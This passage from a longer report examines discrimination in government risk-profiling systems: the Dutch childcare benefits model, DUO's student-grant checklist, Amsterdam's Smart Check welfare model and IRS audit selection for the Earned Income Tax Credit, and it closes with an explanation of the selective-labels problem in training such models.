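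The Institute found enough reason to suspect discrimination to shift the burden of proof. In each complaint, the tax administration would have to show that it had not discriminated, rather than the parent having to prove that it had. The shift matters a great deal for people who never learned why the system had selected them.

### How much of the harm the model caused

Amnesty International calls the use of the model racial profiling. It argues that designers who included nationality as a risk factor must have assumed that people of some nationalities were more likely to break the rules. It also objects that nobody could account for the model's choices, because the model was self-learning and its users could not see how it worked.

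The data protection authority had found discrimination by nationality, but no evidence that Toeslagen had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would. Two years later, the Institute published its figures, which make it much harder to argue that the effects had little to do with ethnic origin but do not prove what the designers assumed. The model grouped all foreign nationalities together, and Toeslagen dropped the indicator when it stopped predicting errors. Both facts fit careless use of a statistical pattern at least as well as a belief about particular groups.

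Parliament's inquiries emphasised failures by all three branches of the state. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found in December 2020 that the tax administration, the legislature and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The second, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), examined fraud policy more widely and in 2024 again held all three branches responsible. In their account, parliament passed harsh laws, managers enforced them without regard to individual circumstances, and judges failed to protect the people who appealed.

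Amnesty's position is more compatible with the inquiries' findings than the title of its report suggests. It says that the discriminatory practices it describes did not cause all the harm, and calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal.

A rough calculation supports the word "small". The model ran from 2013 until July 2020, according to Ministerie van Financiën. At 100 applications a month for about seven years, it would have sent officials about 8,400 applications. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every selection had involved a different family and led to a wrongful debt, the model would account for only a fifth of them. The estimate is uncertain because the monthly number may have varied and not everyone who came forward had a valid claim. CAF staff also consulted the scores at times, so the model may have influenced some cases it did not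 select.

Without the model, CAF would still have investigated whole agencies, and officials would still have reclaimed full allowances over missing signatures. If officials had used the model but not the all-or-nothing approach to recovery, selected parents would have faced discrimination, delays and requests for documents, but a €100 shortfall would not have produced a debt of €11,520. The all-or-nothing approach therefore caused more of the harm. The model helped determine which parents were exposed to it, and it exposed parents of foreign descent far more often than others.

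The all-or-nothing approach also limited what better human review could have achieved, because an official who understood every risk score would still have applied it to any error in the file.

### Redress and the call to stop profiling

In January 2021 the government announced a fixed payment for victims. By June, 19,000 parents had received €30,000, or more if their losses were greater. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing for the discrimination itself. Whether people should receive separate compensation because of the model was still undecided in 2024.

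The government also set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) in 2022, partly in response to the scandal. In *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), the commission advised public bodies to stop current uses of data-driven profiling, such as deciding whom to check for fraud, and to limit its further spread. The commission argued that models trained on past enforcement reproduce earlier discrimination, that people rarely know an agency has profiled them, and that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. It recommended checking either a random selection of cases or all of them.

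NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described this as a temporary halt until safeguards were in place. The commission sets no end date in its own summary, but adds that if the government continues profiling anyway, it must test for discriminatory effects beforehand, monitor the systems continuously and show that they do not discriminate.

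The alternatives would have been difficult for Toeslagen because it had only enough staff to check 100 applications a month. It could not have examined all 583,000 households, and a random draw would have reached about one in 5,800 each month. Random checks would have spread the burden evenly and measured how common errors were, but they would have prevented few of them. The commission's case is stronger where an agency has never shown that its model finds more errors than random selection would.

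On 10 June 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed that parliament ask the government to carry out the recommendations. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, gave no substantive answer in his letter to parliament of 2 July, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). He wrote that the cabinet would respond to the advice and the commission's final report together, but that he could not yet say when. The final report had appeared in June and repeated the call to stop profiling.

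## Dutch student-grant checks and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the Dutch agency that handles student finance, had already switched to random checks, the alternative that the state commission recommended. DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 it used a short checklist to help choose whose address to verify with a home visit. The checklist led to discrimination even though it avoided two of the main criticisms of the childcare benefits model: it left out nationality, and an official could have worked out any student's score by hand.

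In the same period the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a machine-learning model for screening welfare applications. The city tested it for bias, corrected it and took outside advice, then abandoned it after a live trial. DUO's checklist is evidence on whether simple rules are safe, and Smart Check is evidence on whether careful engineering is enough.

### DUO's three criteria

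The checklist scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists four types of education, from basic vocational courses to university, five age bands and eight distance bands, which make 160 possible combinations. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents scored higher. Scores ran from 0 to 180. DUO called 80 or more "very high" risk and 60 to 79 "high" risk, while a score of 0 meant the risk was unknown, for example because DUO had no address for the parents.

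The distance criterion makes sense because a student who claims to rent a room two streets from the family home may well still live at home. Staff used the risk categories to decide whom to investigate, then looked at those students' social media and at who else was registered at the address before choosing whom to visit. Students whom DUO found to be cheating had to repay the grant and pay a fine.

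In 2023 journalists surveyed more than 80 lawyers and found that 97% of the accused students in the lawyers' cases came from migrant backgrounds, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of everyone accused, so the survey could not show how much the checklist had contributed. DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on students' origins, and the office supplied them only for groups, to protect privacy. In these figures, students had a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent had been born outside Europe.

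The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed these figures in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*. Ad Valvas reported that the checklist was twice as likely to label students with a non-European background "high risk" as students of Dutch descent.

### How neutral criteria stood in for origin

Holstege and colleagues show where the difference came from. They used software that groups people with similar characteristics into clusters whose rates of "high risk" labels differ, without using any data on origin. They then estimated each cluster's make-up from the statistics office's figures. The results for 2014 cover 214,599 students.

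| Typical students in the cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At university, far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| In higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| In vocational education, close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Even if origin made no difference within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would still have received a high-risk label, compared with 18% of the others, based on the figures in the table. Origin was not on the checklist, but type of education and distance were correlated with it and so acted as proxies.

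On age alone, students with a non-European background would have tended to score lower, because the checklist gave younger students more points and these students were more common among those over 22. But they were also heavily overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents, a group that scored high on both age and distance. Removing suspicious criteria one by one can therefore miss a proxy that arises only when criteria are combined.

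European law allows a rule that indirectly discriminates through a proxy if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. It therefore matters whether the criteria predicted misuse. DUO's earlier checks are poor evidence of this because they give outcomes only for students DUO chose to check, a problem known as selective labels that a random sample avoids. Holstege and colleagues had outcomes for only 3,179 students, all of whom DUO had reviewed manually, so they compared how often the checklist labelled students high risk, not how often it was right.

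DUO's internal review, *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), included a separate analysis by Algorithm Audit. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the review had found the statistical link between type of education and misuse too weak to justify using type of education as a criterion. They added that Dutch equal treatment law does not protect against distinctions on that basis. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes the checks as discrimination based on socio-economic status as well as race.

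### What DUO's staff added

Manual selection by staff contributed more to the disparity than the checklist did. Ad Valvas reported that staff manually selected students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students, and that a 1.8-fold difference remained within the low-risk group. The accounting firm PwC, which investigated for the education ministry, found that staff had carried out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived, according to DutchNews.nl. Looking for relatives at the address may also have contributed, because a student who really rents a room from an aunt looks suspicious on paper.

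Two lawyers and a student had reported their suspicions of ethnic profiling to DUO, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*. The agency had said that it never received any such signals. PwC found that people had known since 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students with names that did not sound Dutch.

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the checklist in June 2023 and had DUO select students at random. He said, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), that origin had never been a criterion but that people with a migration background met the criteria more often. His explanation is accurate for the checklist but does not account for what staff did next. The government apologised in March 2024 and later announced a €61 million compensation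 plan.

The checklist had only 160 combinations, so DUO could have audited it far more easily than a machine-learning model. But DUO used it to score more than 350,000 students over eleven years before anyone audited it. Finding the bias also required obtaining data on students' origin.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

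Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals.

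For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each piece of information. The model used 15 pieces of information, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee for review.

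The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, so it too relied on selective labels. More than half of the examples were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The designers removed age and other variables in response to criticism from the Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

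### Four ways to measure the same bias

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model that show how much its fairness depends on the definition used.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
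| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, compared with 60% of the others. When groups differ like this, no imperfect model can satisfy every definition of fairness. If Smart Check had flagged 40 of every 100 people in each group, 15 of them wrongly, it would have treated the groups equally on three of the measures. But those 15 people would be 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation and about 38% of the non-Dutch ones.

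Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a reasonable choice for a tool that can send an investigator to someone's home, but it is a political judgement that could not be derived from the data.

### Reweighting the training data

In a trial without consequences for applicants, the original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

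To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled worth investigating, counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 would give both groups about 50. The designers adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Variables that stand in for nationality then help less in predicting the label, so the trained model relies on them less. The designers need each person's nationality to set the weights, even though the model never uses it to score anyone.

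Reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity also grew. The city had not tested whether the model treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could also hide unequal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women.

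### The live pilot

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications between April and August 2023 and flagged 408 of them. Applicants could opt out, but none did. For each flagged application, an employee answered six checklist questions, including whether the three data points that most influenced the model's score clearly suggested a problem. If the employee agreed with the flag, an investigator took over, and a third person made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

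In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Nobody has firmly established why. The pilot was small, so chance may explain part of the difference. If half the flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a gap that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The count of wrong flags also depended on employees' judgements of who merited investigation, and those judgements could be biased too.

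Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city's project page on Openresearch.amsterdam states that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, drawing on the city's final evaluation, also reports that the model selected applications more effectively.

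The sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The joint investigation reported that they did, but according to Lighthouse's own account of its methods, the model had fully replaced them. The procedure Çapkurt describes fits Lighthouse's account. If that account is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had handled earlier applications, which is weak evidence for either conclusion.

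Excessive flagging would have been fairly easy to fix by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city executive responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Staff had wanted about another year of testing. In April 2024, the city council agreed to stop the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

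The city defends Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The city says the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases more accurately, which spared people needless investigations. Those claims rest on tests from before the pilot, but the city kept them when it last changed the entry in September 2025.

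Çapkurt objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. This is a fair criticism of the reason Groot Wassink gave, though the pilot had not shown a benefit large enough to justify much risk. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that measurements and technical corrections are never sufficient to prevent discrimination, because discrimination also depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can get mistakes corrected. Amsterdam's three-stage review addressed some of this. The testing exposed the problem before the city adopted the model, but it could not guarantee that a correction made on old cases would hold for new applicants.

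De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam instead went back to screening by caseworkers. It had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

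## How the US tax authority chooses whom to audit

Researchers with access to US tax records simulated different ways for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, to choose whom to audit among people claiming a credit for low-paid workers. They changed the objective used to select audits, whereas Amsterdam's designers kept Smart Check's objective and tried to make the model fairer by changing how much each past case counted in training. The IRS audited Black claimants almost three times as often as other claimants. In the simulations, with a different objective, it would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants.

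### From tax return to audit

The IRS chooses returns to audit in several ways and, like the Dutch government with SyRI, keeps the details secret. Its best-known selection tool, the Discriminant Function System, gives a return a "DIF score" that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that some audit programmes rank returns by all their likely errors combined. Before an audit begins, examiners read each selected return and decide which items to question.

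People who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) usually face a more automated procedure. The credit supports workers on low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so the government pays out any part that exceeds the tax a person owes. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. For 2014, the year that Elzayn and colleagues mainly studied, it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. To count, a child must be related to the claimant in one of the permitted ways, be young enough, and have lived with the claimant for more than half the year.

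The IRS has no direct record of where a child lived, so it uses a selection tool called the Dependent Database to find doubtful claims. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps. The software compares each return with outside records, including a federal register of child support orders and custody, and Social Security records that link children to their parents. Rules flag returns that look wrong, and a model gives each flagged return a risk score. The IRS removes returns it has already selected for other reasons and ranks the rest. A separate planning tool calculates how many audits of each type the staff can handle each month.

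The Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014, and no examiner reviewed its choices first. GAO found that some of the database's risk scores differed by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

The IRS conducts 94% of EITC audits by mail, and about two-thirds of them start before it has paid the refund. In those cases it freezes the part of the refund that comes from the credit and asks the taxpayer for proof. If no answer arrives by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim. The taxpayer can appeal within the IRS or go to court, but must first understand the letter and respond to it.

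Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 ended because the taxpayer never replied. Software had chosen these returns, and nobody weighed evidence about where the child lived, so selection came close to deciding the claim.

Some people who do not reply have probably claimed money they were not entitled to. IRS officials told GAO that past research did not suggest large numbers of non-responders were eligible, though they acknowledged that some were. But people also fail to reply because they have moved, read little English or lack the documents. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others.

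Unanswered audits also make the selection look more accurate. The IRS tracks its "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the return as filed. If a taxpayer never answers an audit of a refund that has not been paid, the IRS counts the audit as a change. Suppose that it audits 100 people awaiting refunds, of whom 30 never reply, 14 prove that their return was right and 56 are found to have made an error. The official no-change rate is 14%, but among those who replied it is 20%. Planners use past results to decide which types of return to audit, so they may favour types whose filers rarely answer. GAO recommended excluding unanswered audits from the rate, and the IRS agreed.

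### Estimating audit rates by race

The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood, usually an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They used about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. Their calculation assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are independent of one another among people of the same race. That is probably false, but the results changed little when the researchers used the neighbourhood alone.

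They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method divides each return between the groups. If *b* is the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and *Y* is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it did not, the audit rate for Black taxpayers is

$$\frac{\sum_i b_i Y_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

A return with a 0.7 probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second method fits a straight line, *Y* = α + β*b*, to all the returns, where *Y* is whether the return was audited and *b* is the probability that the taxpayer is Black. The slope β is the estimated difference in audit rates between people who are certainly Black and people who are certainly not.

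The first method understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits, because it assigns some of their audits to the other group. The second overstates the gap if, within each racial group, people with a higher probability face more audits, perhaps because they have lower incomes. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers tested both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants.

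The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second gave a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Nearly all of the gap came from audits by mail. Results were comparable for four other years between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers are audited more often partly because they claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. In the researchers' main calculation, this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. At least 70% comes from unequal audit rates among claimants, although other ways of dividing the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but were the subject of 43% of EITC audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit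 rates*. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependants, at more than four percentage points.

The Dependent Database accounted for 78.5% of the racial gap in audits among EITC claimants. Race is not one of its inputs, so the IRS is unlikely to have treated Black claimants differently on purpose. When the study first appeared, the legal news site Above the Law guessed that the algorithm responsible was the DIF score.

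### What happens when only the objective changes

Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. Black claimants tended to underpay by larger amounts, but this does not fully explain why they were audited more.

To find out why, they simulated other ways of selecting EITC returns. They used about 72,000 IRS research audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which avoids the problem of selective labels. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, so the researchers could treat the EITC claimants among them as a small population whose errors were known. They trained a model on much the same information that the IRS has when it selects returns, ranked the claimants by its predictions and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for EITC returns. They did this once to find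 total unpaid tax and once to find wrongly claimed refundable credits. They also ranked the claimants by their actual errors, which no agency could know in advance.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
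| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The simulation based on predicted credit overclaims comes close to what the IRS did. This result fits official descriptions of the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for credits. When the model predicts total unpaid tax instead, the disparity reverses, even though the claimants, information and number of audits are the same.

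Suppose one claimant claims a child who lived elsewhere and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides so much business income that he appears poor enough to qualify for a $3,000 credit, and he also owes $15,000 in tax. A tool that looks for credit overclaims ranks the first claimant higher because it ignores the $15,000, while a tool that looks for total unpaid tax ranks the second far higher. Credits have a maximum value, but hidden income can produce a tax bill of any size.

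The two kinds of error occur at different rates in the two groups. The researchers estimate that about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed at least one dependant, compared with 16% of non-Black claimants. The credit's rules may contribute, because people who live with a partner but are not married generally cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 1% of cases with the most hidden business income.

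The objective explains only part of the disparity. Ranking by actual credit overclaims produces a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but using predictions widens it to about 1.8, close to the real gap of almost 2. The prediction errors therefore differ by race. One likely reason is that the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father. Fathers missing from those records are harder to verify, which could also help explain the wide gap among unmarried men with dependants.

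### What a different objective would cost

An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS selected returns by predicted total unpaid tax instead of predicted credit overclaims, the share of these more expensive audits would rise from 3% to 93%. The average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345, and the average unpaid tax found would rise from $5,952 to $10,164. Each audit would therefore cost about $312 more and find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax.

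On these figures, the change pays for itself if the IRS gets the money to keep auditing the same number of claimants. With a fixed budget, it could audit only about a tenth as many, and would have to find an average of about $60,000 per audit to match the previous total. An average that high seems unlikely, even if the IRS concentrated on the returns with the highest predictions. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first.

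Thomas Hertz, a co-author of the study who works at the IRS, made a related objection to its 2023 version. In Thomson Reuters' *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study*, he noted that a research audit takes about 18 hours, while an ordinary EITC audit by mail takes about an hour and a half. The study's revenue estimates assumed research audits. The 2024 version adds a more cautious calculation based on the hours examiners spent on research audits and reports similar results, but the IRS would still need many more hours of skilled work.

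A cheaper compromise would rank returns by total unpaid tax but keep the share of business audits unchanged, so the IRS would not have to shift more of its audits to complicated returns. In the simulation, this selected more Black claimants than ranking without the limit did, but the disparity was still smaller than under the IRS's actual selection.

The study has other limits. It compares Black taxpayers only with everyone else, so it cannot show how other minorities fare. The simulated model is not the IRS's own, which the researchers could examine but not describe in full. They also judged the alternatives mainly by the tax found, the cost of finding it and the racial gap. A full comparison would also consider how far each kind of audit deters cheating, how many honest people it burdens and how much of the tax the IRS would collect.

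The IRS has both practical and political reasons to pursue credit overclaims. Officials told GAO that these audits are quick and that EITC claims contain many errors. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid incorrectly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in return for Republican support for the credit's funding, and federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments.

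Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other unpaid tax. That priority is a policy decision, and an expert who checked only how accurately the Dependent Database finds credit overclaims would not question it. Prioritizing total unpaid tax instead would also be a policy decision, and it would shift audits towards people with hidden business income.

### What the IRS changed

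In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. That September the IRS (2023) wrote that its own research had broadly confirmed them and that it had begun changing how it selected EITC cases.

The largest change was in the number of audits. The division that handles most Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits opened 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107 over the same period.

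Fewer EITC audits reduce the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, because most of that gap came from these audits. But they do not by themselves make selection among EITC claimants more even. If the IRS had halved the 2014 audit rates to 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for other claimants, Black claimants would still have been audited almost three times as often.

The IRS also changed how it selects cases by introducing a new scoring model for the Dependent Database in 2024 and working with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents. This helped more for mothers than for fathers, and information about Black and Hispanic fathers was still more likely to be missing than information about white fathers. The IRS had also been selecting fixed numbers of cases from some categories, even though people who file early in the season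 differ from those who file late. It now adjusts the numbers to find the most productive cases, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

In one pilot project, the IRS planned to test a machine-learning model that could replace the Dependent Database's rules. In another, which began in August 2024, a model selects EITC returns with doubtful business expenses for audit by mail. The second project tests the study's main suggestion and could show whether the IRS can pursue larger amounts of unpaid tax without costly in-person audits.

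The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration objected that the IRS had set no goals for reducing racial disparities and so could not tell whether its changes had worked. IRS managers replied that they would compare future results with the disparities already measured, and that they aimed to select people solely by their risk of noncompliance. That aim does not specify which kind of noncompliance counts. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

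### Staff cuts and gaps in the AI inventory

The IRS then lost many of the employees it would need for more complex audits. Its audit and collection staff shrank by about 27% from fiscal year 2024 to 2025, and it started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The division for small businesses and the self-employed opened no new audits from March to September 2025. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 also fell, by 27%, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

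Audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Treasury officials point to a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal year 2026, but Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* notes that most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, not from audits.

The IRS plans to use more AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in the agency's internal inventory as of June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022. Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. Most of the 43 produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the case, a step the Dependent Database lacks.

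Cuts also affected the people who build and oversee these tools. The IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, and the AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff. That team stopped checking the quality of entries in the inventory of AI uses in early 2025. GAO found 62 entries with at least one problem, and more than a quarter of all the uses had no stated benefit. The inventory also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online.

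One entry covered a tool the IRS developed to help select returns for research audits. Two other divisions later adopted it to choose taxpayers for risk-based audits. GAO argued that each use needed its own entry because the risks and benefits could differ. The IRS disagreed, saying all the uses had a similar goal. GAO's argument is stronger because research audits measure how common errors are, while risk-based audits concentrate the burden on the people a model selects.

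The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including planning for the missing skills and improving the inventory. In February 2026 it brought back central reviews for the AI uses it considers most consequential. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September the IRS was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

An official in the research unit told GAO that the IRS might never deploy one model for ranking returns, because the agency may have no staff left to carry out the audits. Other officials warned that with fewer audits, the IRS would have too little data on outcomes to train new models or update existing ones when tax law changes.

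## Why selection models are hard to evaluate

More audits would give the IRS more outcomes for training its models, but mostly for the kinds of returns it already chooses to examine. Toeslagen, DUO and Amsterdam had the same problem with records of their own past checks. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its usual name in machine learning. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since the 1980s. Verification bias distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients go on to have the definitive examination.

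Let *X* stand for the recorded facts about a tax return. *Y* is 1 if the return is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *S* is 1 if someone selected it for audit and 0 if nobody did. The agency wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance that a return with those facts is wrong. Its audit records give it P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1), the chance among returns that someone selected. The two are related as follows:

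$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) = P(S{=}1 \mid X)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X, S{=}1) + P(S{=}0 \mid X)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid X, S{=}0)$$

The agency can calculate every term except the last, the error rate among returns that nobody opened. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on cases that people chose to investigate estimates how likely a problem is when a person already suspects one.

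### How unrecorded tips mislead a model

Suppose a tax office handles two groups of 1,000 returns, and 10% in each group are wrong. In group A, inspectors follow tips from the public but do not record them. In group B, they have no tips and audit a few returns at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong returns | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Audited | 200, from tips | 20, at random |
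| Wrong returns found | 80 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong returns among those not audited | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 98 of 980 (10%) |

A model trained on these audits learns an error rate of 40% for group A and 10% for group B, a difference produced by the inspectors' tips, and so it sends future audits to group A. If the office did 100 more audits this year, it would find about two or three errors if it did them all in group A and ten if it did them all in group B. If next year it replaced the tips with the model and audited 220 returns from group A, it would find about 22 errors instead of the 82 it found this year.

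The office might not notice the mistake if inspectors kept using tips and the model only moved the 20 random audits from group B to group A. The overall hit rate would fall only from 37.3% to about 36.6%. The office would also stop receiving results from group B, so it would have no data to correct the model's estimate if errors there became more common. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general case, in which an organisation publishes a model, sees outcomes only for people whose scores pass a threshold, and uses those outcomes to build the next model. Police forces face a similar loop when they use crime records to direct patrols.

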